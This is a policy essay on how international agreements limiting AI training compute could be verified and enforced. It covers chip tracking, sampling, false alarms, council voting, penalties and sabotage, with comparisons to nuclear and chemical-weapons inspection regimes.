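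Baker and colleagues suggest how the two sides could guard such a building together. The body would provide and operate the chips, so it could trust the results. The inspected party would control what left the building, whether through cables or on storage devices carried by staff, so it could be sure that only the agreed verdict got out.

The neutral centre also needs reliable hashes from the company's own data centres, and Harack and colleagues describe two ways to get them. One uses confidential computing, a security feature in some leading AI chips that lets two parties run a program on their combined data while learning only the result. The chips can then provide evidence of what they ran. This method could start soonest because the feature already exists, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that its confidentiality probably can't withstand every attack a state could mount.

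The other way is to attach equipment to the network. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that would sit on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world and hash whatever passed through. The inspected company could check that only the hashes were sent to the body. The two sides wouldn't have to trust any single processor, which is a considerable advantage because Harack and colleagues say nobody can verify the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months, plus fairly cheap parts. The device would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, but it wouldn't directly prevent the work.

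Harack and colleagues think that engineers could design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips in perhaps several months of focused effort. New features inside chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and then replace enough of the old ones. They judge that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could do so within a few years if they made a serious effort.

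*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is less optimistic. It calls a mutually trusted computing facility "a tall order" and expects most verification methods to need years of research. The experts whom the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted about building verification into hardware disagreed even more. The most optimistic estimate was that large-scale production would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic was that it would never work. The estimates may differ partly because they include different things. Building a device might take only a few months, but persuading two rival intelligence services that it is safe could take much longer.

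### Six layers of evidence

A body that relied on one kind of device might be unable to check compliance if somebody found a flaw in that device. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough by itself.

| Layer | Evidence it provides | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what a chip ran | Some features exist, but probably not secure enough |
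| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Needs research; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power use and other outward signs of activity | Needs research and large-scale production |
| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from staff | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews | Employees' answers to agreed questions | Could start with little preparation |
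| National intelligence | Findings from human sources, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Already exists, but belongs to states |

The chips' own records could be the most precise evidence, since every other layer provides only indirect evidence from outside the chips. But chipmakers have a mixed record on security. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD security technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't fix hardware flaws in finished chips. Replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion. By comparison, one funder mentioned by Baker and colleagues gave $4.1 million in 2024 for research on one leading family of add-on devices.

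*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms and reaches similar conclusions. Physical inspection, cloud companies' billing records and coarse monitoring of power use are ready now. On-chip counters that measure computation, and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that the on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began at the end of 2026, they would be in general use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari thinks the equipment doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces that an inspector will find.

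An agreement that took effect next year would therefore rely heavily on people. Frontier models have required large teams. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credited 287 contributors, and Google's on its first Gemini models credited 1,254. Some team members might report violations if they could do so confidentially, met inspectors regularly and didn't risk their careers. To limit leaks, the agreement's members could decide in advance which questions inspectors may ask. Nobody knows how well this would work against a government that told only a few loyal people about a violation. Baker and colleagues also expect teams to shrink as AI takes over more of the research, which would leave fewer potential witnesses.

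The layers can still be strong together. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 87.5% of the time. The layers also protect one another, because someone who tampers with a sensor may need help from colleagues who could report it. But they all have to cover the same kinds of violation. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will choose whichever kind the body is least likely to notice. If the body catches 95% of violations at declared sites and 20% of those elsewhere, such a cheat will operate elsewhere and face a 20% chance of being caught.

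### Sites that nobody declared

The sampling formula covers only the jobs on the body's list. Suppose a company accurately declares 100,000 jobs but carries out its forbidden run in a building it never mentioned. None of the declared jobs break the rule, so the chance of finding a violation is 1 − (1 − 0)^k, which is zero however many jobs the body checks.

Inspectors can search for such a building or for the chips inside it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends concentrating on the chips, because they come from a narrow supply chain and a developer may be able to spread training over many small sites. The body would count the chips at declared sites, install cameras and track new chips from the factory until they are destroyed. It could also check a chip's location remotely. A server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Since no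 signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Existing chips are a bigger difficulty. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covered only about 15% of the total, although Epoch AI didn't try to include smaller sites.

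Large data centres are easier to find than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images can reliably reveal ordinary data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Electricity records can help confirm what such a site is. Smaller data centres look more like other commercial buildings, and there are many more candidates to check. By one estimate, 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single study using public information, so intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But it applies only to buildings that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal.

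At the rate used earlier, 10,000 H100s would reach the limit of 10²⁵ operations in about a month. If better algorithms led the members to lower the limit to 10²⁴, 1,000 chips could reach it in the same time, and a site that small would be much harder to find. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect searches for hidden sites to fail before monitoring of declared sites does. Tracking new chips should gradually reduce the problem, since a hidden stock that nobody can replenish will fall further behind.

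In the meantime, the body would need tips. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. A common body would probably depend on those services too, because few states would let an international organisation spy on them. A whistleblower or a friendly government might name a suspicious building. The body could then ask to see it, and its own inspectors would have to confirm the tip.

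Governments could practise some of this now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using export controls as a trial for wider AI agreements. An auditor could direct a live video tour of a foreign data centre to confirm that American chips were still there, or check whether a buyer's stated use for the chips fitted its business. Inspectors would gain experience, though mostly with buyers who want more chips and so have a reason to cooperate.

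### Three inspections or seven

A visit to a suspected site reveals more than a test in a sealed data centre, so states are likely to want a limit on visits. The United States and the Soviet Union argued over such a limit when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Scientists could detect explosions in the air, under water and in space fairly well. But Goodby recalls in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* that the sensors of the time couldn't always distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes. So inspectors would have to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors.

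According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the United States suggested 20 inspections a year in 1960 and the Soviet Union offered three. The following year Moscow withdrew its offer, saying the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". In December 1962, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy accepting what he took to be an American offer of two to four. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* traces this belief to informal conversations between the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, and a Soviet deputy foreign minister, with no interpreter present. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. By February 1963 Washington had come down to seven, while Moscow said it might accept two or three.

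An invented example shows what was at stake in the number of inspections. Suppose there are 100 unexplained tremors in a year and five of them are secret tests. Three inspections of randomly chosen tremors would have a 14% chance of finding at least one test, seven would have a 31% chance and twenty a 68% chance. In practice, inspectors would do better by visiting the most suspicious sites first. Scientists can estimate such odds, but they can't say whether 31% is enough. That depends on how much a secret test would help the cheat, how badly the cheat would suffer if caught, and how much spying the inspected country will tolerate for the sake of better odds. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) treats both three and seven as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

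Officials in Washington disagreed about a complete test ban. Goodby says the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, supported it, while the CIA doubted that anyone could verify it. By April 1963 the country's military chiefs opposed any treaty that didn't allow small tests. In July, Khrushchev ruled out all inspections. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then banned tests everywhere except underground, and the United States prepared for larger underground tests.

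Daley applies this history to a US–Chinese agreement under which each country would declare large training runs in advance. A joint technical secretariat would compare records of chip use with lists of chips and request access when the two didn't match. He warns that better analysis would help inspectors detect violations but would also let them infer more secrets from the same evidence. Domestic opponents could then cite any remaining uncertainty to demand more inspection.

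Governments should find it easier to agree on how many jobs the body samples than on how many visits it makes. If only verdicts leave the neutral data centre, sampling 3,000 jobs instead of 300 reveals little more to the rival. Each visit, however, lets foreigners into a building that may be a weapons laboratory or may have nothing to do with AI, so governments could well spend months arguing over whether to allow three visits a year or seven.

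### Research, weapons and other hard cases

Some rules would be hard to check even with many visits. Much research on algorithms, for example, needs only a small cluster of chips, and some needs none. Inspectors could interview researchers, but they would be relying on people's honesty. They could also look for unfamiliar methods in declared training runs, but this would reveal a discovery only after it had been made.

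Small-scale use of a finished model raises a similar problem, because someone who has copied the model may be able to run it on too few chips to show up in compute accounting. The best protection is to stop the weights from leaving a monitored data centre.

Rules on military uses of AI are hard to verify for both technical and political reasons. A drone moves around, and an army has good reasons not to let a rival examine its software. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as barely verifiable today and expect only limited improvement after five years of serious effort.

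The members could leave weapons out of the agreement, as the 1963 negotiators left out underground tests. But military data centres may use the same kinds of chips as civilian ones. If a government could secretly move chips into exempt sites, the body couldn't be confident that it had accounted for the rest. Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centres built into containers, which inspectors could examine and fit with monitors before an army took them to a secret location. The army would have to trust that the monitors didn't reveal where the container had gone.

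## How a finding of violation leads to a penalty

Suppose a sensor at one of the three companies' data centres records more power use than the declared jobs should have needed. The cause might be forbidden training, a faulty sensor or a mistake in the paperwork. The common body has to find out which before its members punish anyone, and several people can stop the case along the way. Writers on verification often say little about this process. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, for example, does not cover enforcement.

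### From alarm to restoration

The body would begin by asking the company to explain. Baker and colleagues note that studies of arms control have found permanent consultative commissions helpful at this stage. If the explanation is unconvincing, the body can investigate the site more closely, such as by checking a larger sample of its jobs. That would take the company's time and money, which gives it a reason to keep accurate records. If doubt remains, the company could let the tests release more than a yes or no. As a last step, inspectors might read its code, which would expose the secrets that the sealed facility protects.

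A council of members would then make a formal finding and choose a penalty. Governments would have to carry out the penalty, because the body has no police or customs officers. If a company broke the rule, its own government would normally punish it. If that government refused, the other members would have to decide whether to punish that state.

The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows who would hold power at each step.

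| Step | Who acts | Who can block or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Any member, or the technical body | Nobody |
| Request for explanation | The member with the concern | The accused, which has five days to answer |
| Further inspection | Executive Council | The United States or China; the inspected state can also reject inspectors |
| Formal finding | Executive Council | The United States or China |
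| Choice of penalty | Executive Council | The United States or China |
| Carrying it out | Member governments | Each government, for its own part |
| Restoration | The coalition, by certifying that the activity has stopped | The United States or China |

The draft's deadlines are short for a treaty. It gives a suspected state five days to explain itself, half as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Once the Council calls an inspection, the state has 24 hours to open the site. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. But if the United States or China is the suspect, it can withhold its consent before the inspectors set out.

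Restoration is harder for AI than for most weapons. Inspectors can watch a state dismantle a missile, but a trained model is a file, and deleting one copy doesn't prove there are no others. The company also keeps whatever it learned. The members could instead subtract the excess computing, or perhaps twice that amount, from the company's next allowance, or make it surrender some chips.

A state with a veto can also keep a penalty in place. The Security Council set no end date for the sanctions it imposed on Iraq in 1990, so any permanent member could veto their removal, and most of them lasted until 2003. An AI treaty could avoid this by having each penalty expire unless the council voted to renew it.

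### When half the alarms are false

Even a good check produces many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose 5% of inspected parties are cheating, and a check flags 90% of the cheats but also, wrongly, 5% of the honest parties. Out of 1,000 parties, 50 would be cheats, and the check would flag 45 of them. It would also flag 47 or 48 of the 950 honest parties. The chance that a flagged party is guilty is therefore

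(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 49%.

If the body gave every flagged party a second check of the same quality, with errors unrelated to those of the first, the second check would flag 40 or 41 of the 45 cheats but only two or three of the honest parties. A party that failed both checks would then be guilty about 94% of the time. But requiring both failures would let nine or ten of the 50 cheats escape, instead of five.

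The improvement also depends on the two checks' errors being unrelated. A company running an unusual but legal experiment might set off two power sensors for the same reason. If the repeat check wrongly flagged half of the honest parties that had failed the original, the chance that a party failing both was guilty would rise only to 63%. The body should therefore follow up a power reading with a different kind of evidence, such as re-running jobs or interviewing staff.

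The rarer cheating is, the more likely a failed check is to be a false alarm. If only 1% of parties cheat, a party that fails one check has about a 15% chance of being guilty, and one that fails two independent checks has about a 77% chance. So if an agreement works well and hardly anyone cheats, most failures of a single check will be false alarms.

In the training case, monthly checks of three honest companies would produce about two false alarms a year. If errors were unrelated from month to month, each company would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, but only about a 2% chance of three or more. Several alarms at the same company are therefore much better evidence of a violation than one. Baker and colleagues worry that a party might commit several ambiguous violations that together amount to a serious one. To deter this, they suggest applying part of a penalty, or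 the whole penalty with some probability, even when no single violation is certain.

### How sure to be before acting

The certainty a council needs depends on what a mistake would cost. Let G be the harm that a penalty prevents if the party is guilty, and H the harm it does if the party is innocent. If p is the chance of guilt, the penalty does more good than harm on average when pG exceeds (1 − p)H, which means when

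p > H / (G + H).

If punishing an innocent party would be as bad as letting a guilty one continue, the council should be more than 50% sure of guilt before it imposes a penalty. If it would be 19 times as bad, the council should be more than 95% sure, and the two failed checks in the earlier example would fall just short of that. A third independent failure would raise the chance of guilt to 99.7%, but 27% of cheats would pass at least one of the three checks.

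A short pause needs much less certainty. Baker and colleagues suggest that, in extreme cases, the body could demand that a party switch off some or all of its computing clusters during an investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, a rental price they use in another calculation, pausing 100,000 H100s for a week would cost about $34 million. If the council thought that stopping a real violation was worth ten times as much, it should order the pause whenever the chance of guilt exceeded 9%. If it ordered pauses at a 49% chance of guilt, it would stop roughly one honest company for a week for every violator it stopped. The members could compensate honest companies from a common fund, which would make those companies less likely to resist.

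Pausing first matters most at large sites. As calculated earlier, 100,000 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours, but the accused would have 36 hours just to acknowledge the complaint. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would need about a month, so giving the accused five days to explain and inspecting the next day could still interrupt the run.

A pause can't settle a long dispute, however, because the burden it imposes grows every week and the suspect may simply refuse. Longer delays also make enforcement harder. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of AI performance has been halving about every eight months. If a case took two years, a violator could achieve the same result with an eighth of the chips, and inspectors would have to find a much smaller site.

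### Inspectors who report and a council that punishes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) largely separates finding violations from punishing them. Its inspectors report to the director general, who takes the matter to a board of 35 countries. The board can find a state in breach, tell it to fix the breach, and cut or suspend the agency's assistance to it. Only the conference of all member states can suspend the state's membership privileges. The board also reports the breach to the UN Security Council, which alone can order every UN member to impose sanctions. Such an order needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States.

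The split protects the inspectors to some extent, because they can report what they found without deciding whether to damage a country's economy. It also means that a finding may have no consequences. The board has referred Iran to the Council twice, with very different prospects for Council action.

In February 2006, Russia and China voted for the referral. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and, when Iran did not comply, imposed several rounds of sanctions, starting that December. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that the vote on 9 September 2026 was 23 to 3, this time with Russia and China opposed, along with Niger, and eight countries abstaining. Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog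 board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) notes that new sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them.

That case took almost 15 months to go from a finding to a referral. The board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, as Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026) notes, and the United States joined in later that month. The timing doesn't prove that the finding caused the attack. Iran suspended cooperation after the bombing and has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. ABC News reports that the agency has been unable to verify the state of Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium since then. The agency had put the stockpile at 440.9 kilograms, enough for as many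 as ten bombs if enriched further.

The sponsors of the 2026 resolution included the United States, which was then at war with Iran. The resolution still won a large majority, but Iran could easily present the vote as part of the war. A common body for AI would face the same difficulty if its council included governments that were sanctioning or attacking the accused.

The veto would be an even greater obstacle for AI rules than for nuclear ones. It can protect a friend of a permanent member, as it now protects Iran, but with AI the countries most likely to face a serious finding include two permanent members, the United States and China. If a body referred either country to the Security Council for a violation, that country could veto the penalty.

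### Voting without the accused

The obvious remedy is to take away the accused's vote. Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but may still vote on sanctions or the use of force.

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further for inspections. Any member can demand a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused can take part in that vote. These rules make an inspection hard to block, but no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the rules would work in a serious dispute.

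The World Trade Organization (WTO) also makes rulings hard to block. A ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But the United States refused to approve new appeal judges, and since December 2019 there have been too few to hear a new case. A losing country can therefore stall a ruling by appealing.

A European Union member accused of seriously and persistently breaching the Union's values cannot vote on whether it did so, but all the other governments must agree that it did. When Poland and Hungary both faced proceedings, each promised to protect the other. Excluding the accused therefore achieves little if a single ally can block the decision.

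Removing the accused's vote from the MIRI draft's two-member council would create the opposite problem, because the accuser would be the only judge. A different version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has a 15-member council that makes most decisions by simple majority. The five permanent members of the Security Council have seats on it but no veto. If everyone attended, the accuser would need eight votes whether or not the accused could vote, because eight is a majority of both 15 and 14. This version would be much better at reaching findings against a great power, but great powers would be much less likely to join.

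A smaller panel of five might be a workable compromise, with one seat each for the United States and China and three for countries acceptable to both. The accused would not vote, and a finding would need three of the remaining four votes. Neither power could block a finding against itself, and an accuser would have to persuade at least two of the three neutral members. The two powers might accept this for findings of fact while insisting on a veto over penalties.

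### Penalties and the people they hurt

A third-party body can publish a finding on its own authority if its rules allow, but it will need help from governments to impose any penalty that would seriously hurt a great power.

| Penalty | Who can impose it | Who else it may hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the finding | The common body | The violator's investors and business partners |
| Withdrawing membership benefits | The body's council | Researchers and users in the violator's country |
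| Closing markets | Governments of countries where the violator sells | Customers in those countries |
| Denying chips | Governments that host chip and equipment makers | The makers, and people with harmless uses for the chips |
| Broader sanctions | The Security Council for all states; willing governments for themselves | Trading partners and ordinary citizens |
| Sabotage or force | Any state with the means | Workers and bystanders, and everyone if it leads to a major war |

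Publicity is quick and hard to veto, but it works best against companies that need customers' trust. A government that has decided to race in secret will probably put up with embarrassment. Barring a company from a market can cost it billions, but a military AI project has no sales to lose. Both penalties can also harm an innocent company before it clears its name, so the body should publish a description of the evidence before its verdict.

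Denying chips to a violator is better targeted, because it removes what the violator needs to continue. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and found export controls on AI chips in three of them and on chip-making equipment in two. They think governments could halt the production of new AI chips in an emergency, because few companies can supply the necessary parts. For example, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. Nobody today could build a secret factory capable of making frontier AI chips.

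Export controls act slowly, though. A violator with 100,000 chips would still have 100,000 the day after its suppliers cut it off. If everyone else doubled their stock each year, the violator's share of computing would halve each year. Better algorithms would offset some of that loss. Carlsmith cites an estimate that a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects progress to slow if developers have less computing for experiments. So denying chips would delay a determined violator but not stop it permanently.

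The United States could do much of this against most countries, with help from Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. It would be less effective against China, which already makes its own AI chips, and hardly possible against the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips. Baker and colleagues also point out that blanket export controls affect harmless users, and that verifying how buyers use their chips could let suppliers sell more of them without giving up the controls' security aims.

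Some proposals would disable chips that a violator already has. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking the licences that let chips operate, or making chips deactivate themselves once they exceed a computing limit. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include a "kill switch". Disabling chips would be faster than an export ban and less destructive than bombing. It would also cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, possibly including hospitals, and anyone who stole the codes could disable the chips too.

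Members could instead rely on the threat of ending the deal. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement that only verifies compliance. Each state would know that others would retaliate if it broke the rules, probably by no longer complying or accepting checks themselves. This threat could deter a large violation, but it is too drastic for small ones. If a company exceeded its limit by 2%, few governments would want to restart a dangerous race over it, and the company would know that. Members would need smaller penalties for such cases.

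### What the MIRI draft would do to violators and outsiders

The MIRI draft includes some of these smaller penalties. After finding a violation, the Executive Council could require extra monitoring, restrict a member's AI activities or make it give up AI hardware. It could also call for sanctions. Each country would have to penalise its own researchers for banned work, severely enough to deter them.

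The draft also allows Protective Actions, which range from hacking an AI project to seizing chips or destroying a data centre. They are a last resort, and except in emergencies a state should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The attacking state must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, as soon as security permits. It must not use the action to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements.

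A member can attack without the Council's approval, on evidence it considers credible. The Council's own penalties need the agreement of both the United States and China, so in this respect the draft makes force easier to use than penalties. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but this safeguard is weak if the attacker is the United States or China, because either could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

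The draft also adds to the danger by assuming that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence. A company that trained a large translation model without permission could therefore be subject to Protective Actions, although an attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* would also restrict countries that never joined. Only members could own AI chips or chip factories that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Members would deny outsiders AI chips and the equipment for making them, and would need permission to sell outsiders other advanced chips. Members would also have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop an outsider from developing superintelligence. Protective Actions could apply to outsiders too.

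The legal basis for attacking a country outside the treaty is doubtful, because a treaty can't impose duties on a country without its consent. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack. Some lawyers accept force against an imminent attack, yet a training run is not an attack, and countries may disagree about how dangerous it is. A coalition would face far less legal difficulty if it refused to sell chips to outsiders.

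A country that left the treaty would still be subject to these measures. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and came under UN sanctions after its 2006 nuclear test. They acknowledge that the sanctions didn't stop its weapons programme. It is hard to see how the coalition could make the United States or China give up its chips before leaving, except by threatening force.

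### Sabotage as a fallback

If no council can punish a great power, its rivals may rely on their ability to damage its AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI, by hacking the project or, if necessary, attacking its data centres. They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. A state that expected sabotage would have less reason to try.

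Carlsmith sees an advantage in this, since the threat would arise from existing rivalries, wouldn't need a central authority, and couldn't be blocked by a veto. He also thinks that cooperative agreements may need a background threat of cyber or physical attack, in case a member expels the inspectors and starts building again. Members could strengthen that threat by deliberately putting approved data centres in places that are vulnerable to attack if the agreement breaks down.

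In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union chose to stay vulnerable to each other by agreeing to limit their defences against ballistic missiles. Because each could retaliate, both had a reason not to strike first. Exposed data centres could reassure both sides in the same way. If either openly broke the agreement, the other could destroy the chips before the violator had trained a much more powerful model.

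But this protection would cover only the chips that both sides knew about. A country with a hidden data centre could destroy its rival's exposed ones and continue in secret. Carlsmith calls a system based on mutual sabotage "dangerously unstable", partly because it depends on countries being unable to develop effective defences. A country that saw its rival moving chips underground might attack while it still could.

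Sabotage also has to happen before anyone can be sure it is necessary. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, when the damage is plain. A government considering sabotage would have to act on evidence like the alarms in the earlier example, about half of which were false. A government that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone might act on much weaker evidence. If it considered letting a violation continue 99 times as bad as attacking by mistake, the formula above would justify an attack at any chance of guilt over 1%.

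*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes how a rival's fear of American AI could by itself lead to war. Patell and Guest doubt that powerful AI would necessarily let the United States overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. But a rival that believed it would, and that expected Washington to use the advantage to threaten its survival, might risk nuclear escalation to stop the project. Researchers disagree widely about how likely such a preventive war is. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. They suggest that the United States could reduce the danger by credibly committing not to use AI to threaten its rivals' survival, though a rival certain of an overwhelming American lead would find such promises hard to believe.

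Rivals that want a fallback could choose one that kills fewer people than an airstrike. Scher and colleagues mention that American and Chinese officials could each install switches in the other's large chip clusters to shut them down permanently. They could also keep important AI hardware in other countries, which could confiscate it if a member withdrew. If an alarm turned out to be false, a temporary shutdown would be much safer than a permanent one. Even so, either government could turn off the other's chips at the start of an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan.

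## Past cases that joined a two-party deal to a third-party inspector

Rival governments have tried combining two-party deals with outside inspectors to control uranium, nerve gas and tanks. In five attempts since 1979, they divided the work between the deal and the inspector in different ways. Some of these arrangements have lasted for decades. When others broke down, the result depended on whether the remaining one, the deal or the inspector, could do the job alone.

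### Argentina and Brazil

Generals ruled Argentina and Brazil for much of the 1970s and early 1980s. Both countries secretly learned to enrich uranium, which can fuel a reactor or a bomb, and refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After civilians returned to power, the two governments began showing each other their plants. According to a chronology by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, Brazilians visited Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Argentines visited Brazil's plant at Aramar in 1988. In a November 1990 declaration, the two countries announced a common system for accounting for nuclear material and, according to Nuclear Engineering International, began reciprocal inspections and opened talks with the IAEA. A treaty signed in July 1991 bound each country to use its nuclear material only for peaceful purposes.

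The treaty also created a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). In 2025, ABACC had 98 inspectors, covered 75 facilities and carried out 119 inspections. The two governments lend it the inspectors, who normally inspect sites in the other country. Each country therefore still has its own people inside its neighbour's plants, but they follow common procedures and report to a shared office.

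In December 1991, Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed the *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), which took effect in March 1994. Under it, ABACC collects the plants' records, keeps central accounts, and sends the IAEA its inspection reports and monthly reports of every change in stock. The IAEA then checks ABACC's findings, and must include measurements of its own. The two bodies have to avoid unnecessary duplication, so they agree in advance on estimates of how much inspecting each will do at each plant. Those estimates apply only while ABACC keeps inspecting and reporting as promised. If it stops, a committee of all four parties must meet as soon as possible.

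The two bodies sample the same randomly chosen items together. This disturbs the plants less, but it makes some violations harder to find. Suppose 1% of a plant's containers hold less uranium than the records state. If each body tested its own random 100 containers, together they would have about an 87% chance of finding at least one container that is short of uranium. If both tested the same 100, the chance would be about 63%. Sampling together also lets each body catch the other's errors.

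The agreement protects secrets in a way that AI companies might recognise. If a country considers a plant's design especially sensitive, the IAEA can study the drawings on the country's premises or ABACC's and leave them there. But the country can't use secrecy to avoid a judgement. The IAEA's board can report it to the Security Council if the board finds that inspectors are unable to verify that no material has gone missing. The board doesn't need proof that any has, but it must first give the country every reasonable chance to offer reassurance. The parties can't take that finding to arbitration, though they can take most other disputes to a panel of five arbitrators.

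Both inspectorates still operate. According to NTI, ABACC said in its annual report released in 2015 that it had found no sign of diversion. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, accepted the four-party agreement as an alternative to the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access to look for undeclared work. The agreement requires the four-party committee to meet at least once a year, but the committee held its ninth meeting in 2003, its tenth in December 2008 and its 24th in November 2026.

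The agreement also lets either country take nuclear material out of the normal checks to power a submarine, and the IAEA has no right to classified information about the project. Neither country has tested this gap yet. Brazil planned to have such a submarine by 2021 but has not finished it.

Argentina and Brazil were also easier to reconcile than many rivals. Neither had a nuclear weapon to give up, and by 1991 they were forming a trade bloc together.

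### The United States and the Soviet Union

The United States and the Soviet Union owned nearly all the world's declared chemical weapons. In June 1990, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop producing them and to cut each country's stock to 5,000 tonnes by the end of 2002. Each side would send inspectors to the other's storage sites and destruction plants.

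Negotiators in Geneva were then working on a treaty for every country, the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they left room in it for arrangements like this one. The body that the convention created, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, or OPCW, publishes the text. It requires the organisation's executive council to limit its own checks to whatever complements a two-party agreement, provided the council considers that

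- the agreement's rules on verification are consistent with the convention's,
- carrying out the agreement gives enough assurance that the parties are complying, and
- the parties keep the organisation fully informed about their checks.

Even then, the organisation may monitor how the parties carry out their agreement, and each party must still declare its weapons to the organisation. The superpowers could have done most of the inspecting themselves, but not kept the results secret.

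The convention also gave them a financial reason to check each other. A country normally pays for the international verification of its own weapons. If the council accepts a two-party arrangement, all members share the cost of the organisation's remaining checks, on a scale that charges richer countries more. Suppose full verification of one country's weapons costs $10 million a year, and the organisation's reduced checks cost $2 million. If that country pays 22% of the common budget, its bill would fall from $10 million to $440,000, plus the cost of its own inspectors.

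The superpowers never used these rules. They could not settle the details of the inspections or of Russia's plans to convert old weapons factories to civilian use, and the 1990 agreement never took effect. When the convention came into force in 1997, the OPCW's inspectors had to do all the inspections. American and Russian weapons made up more than 90% of the roughly 72,000 tonnes that all members declared. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017 and the United States in 2023, long after the convention's original ten-year deadline.

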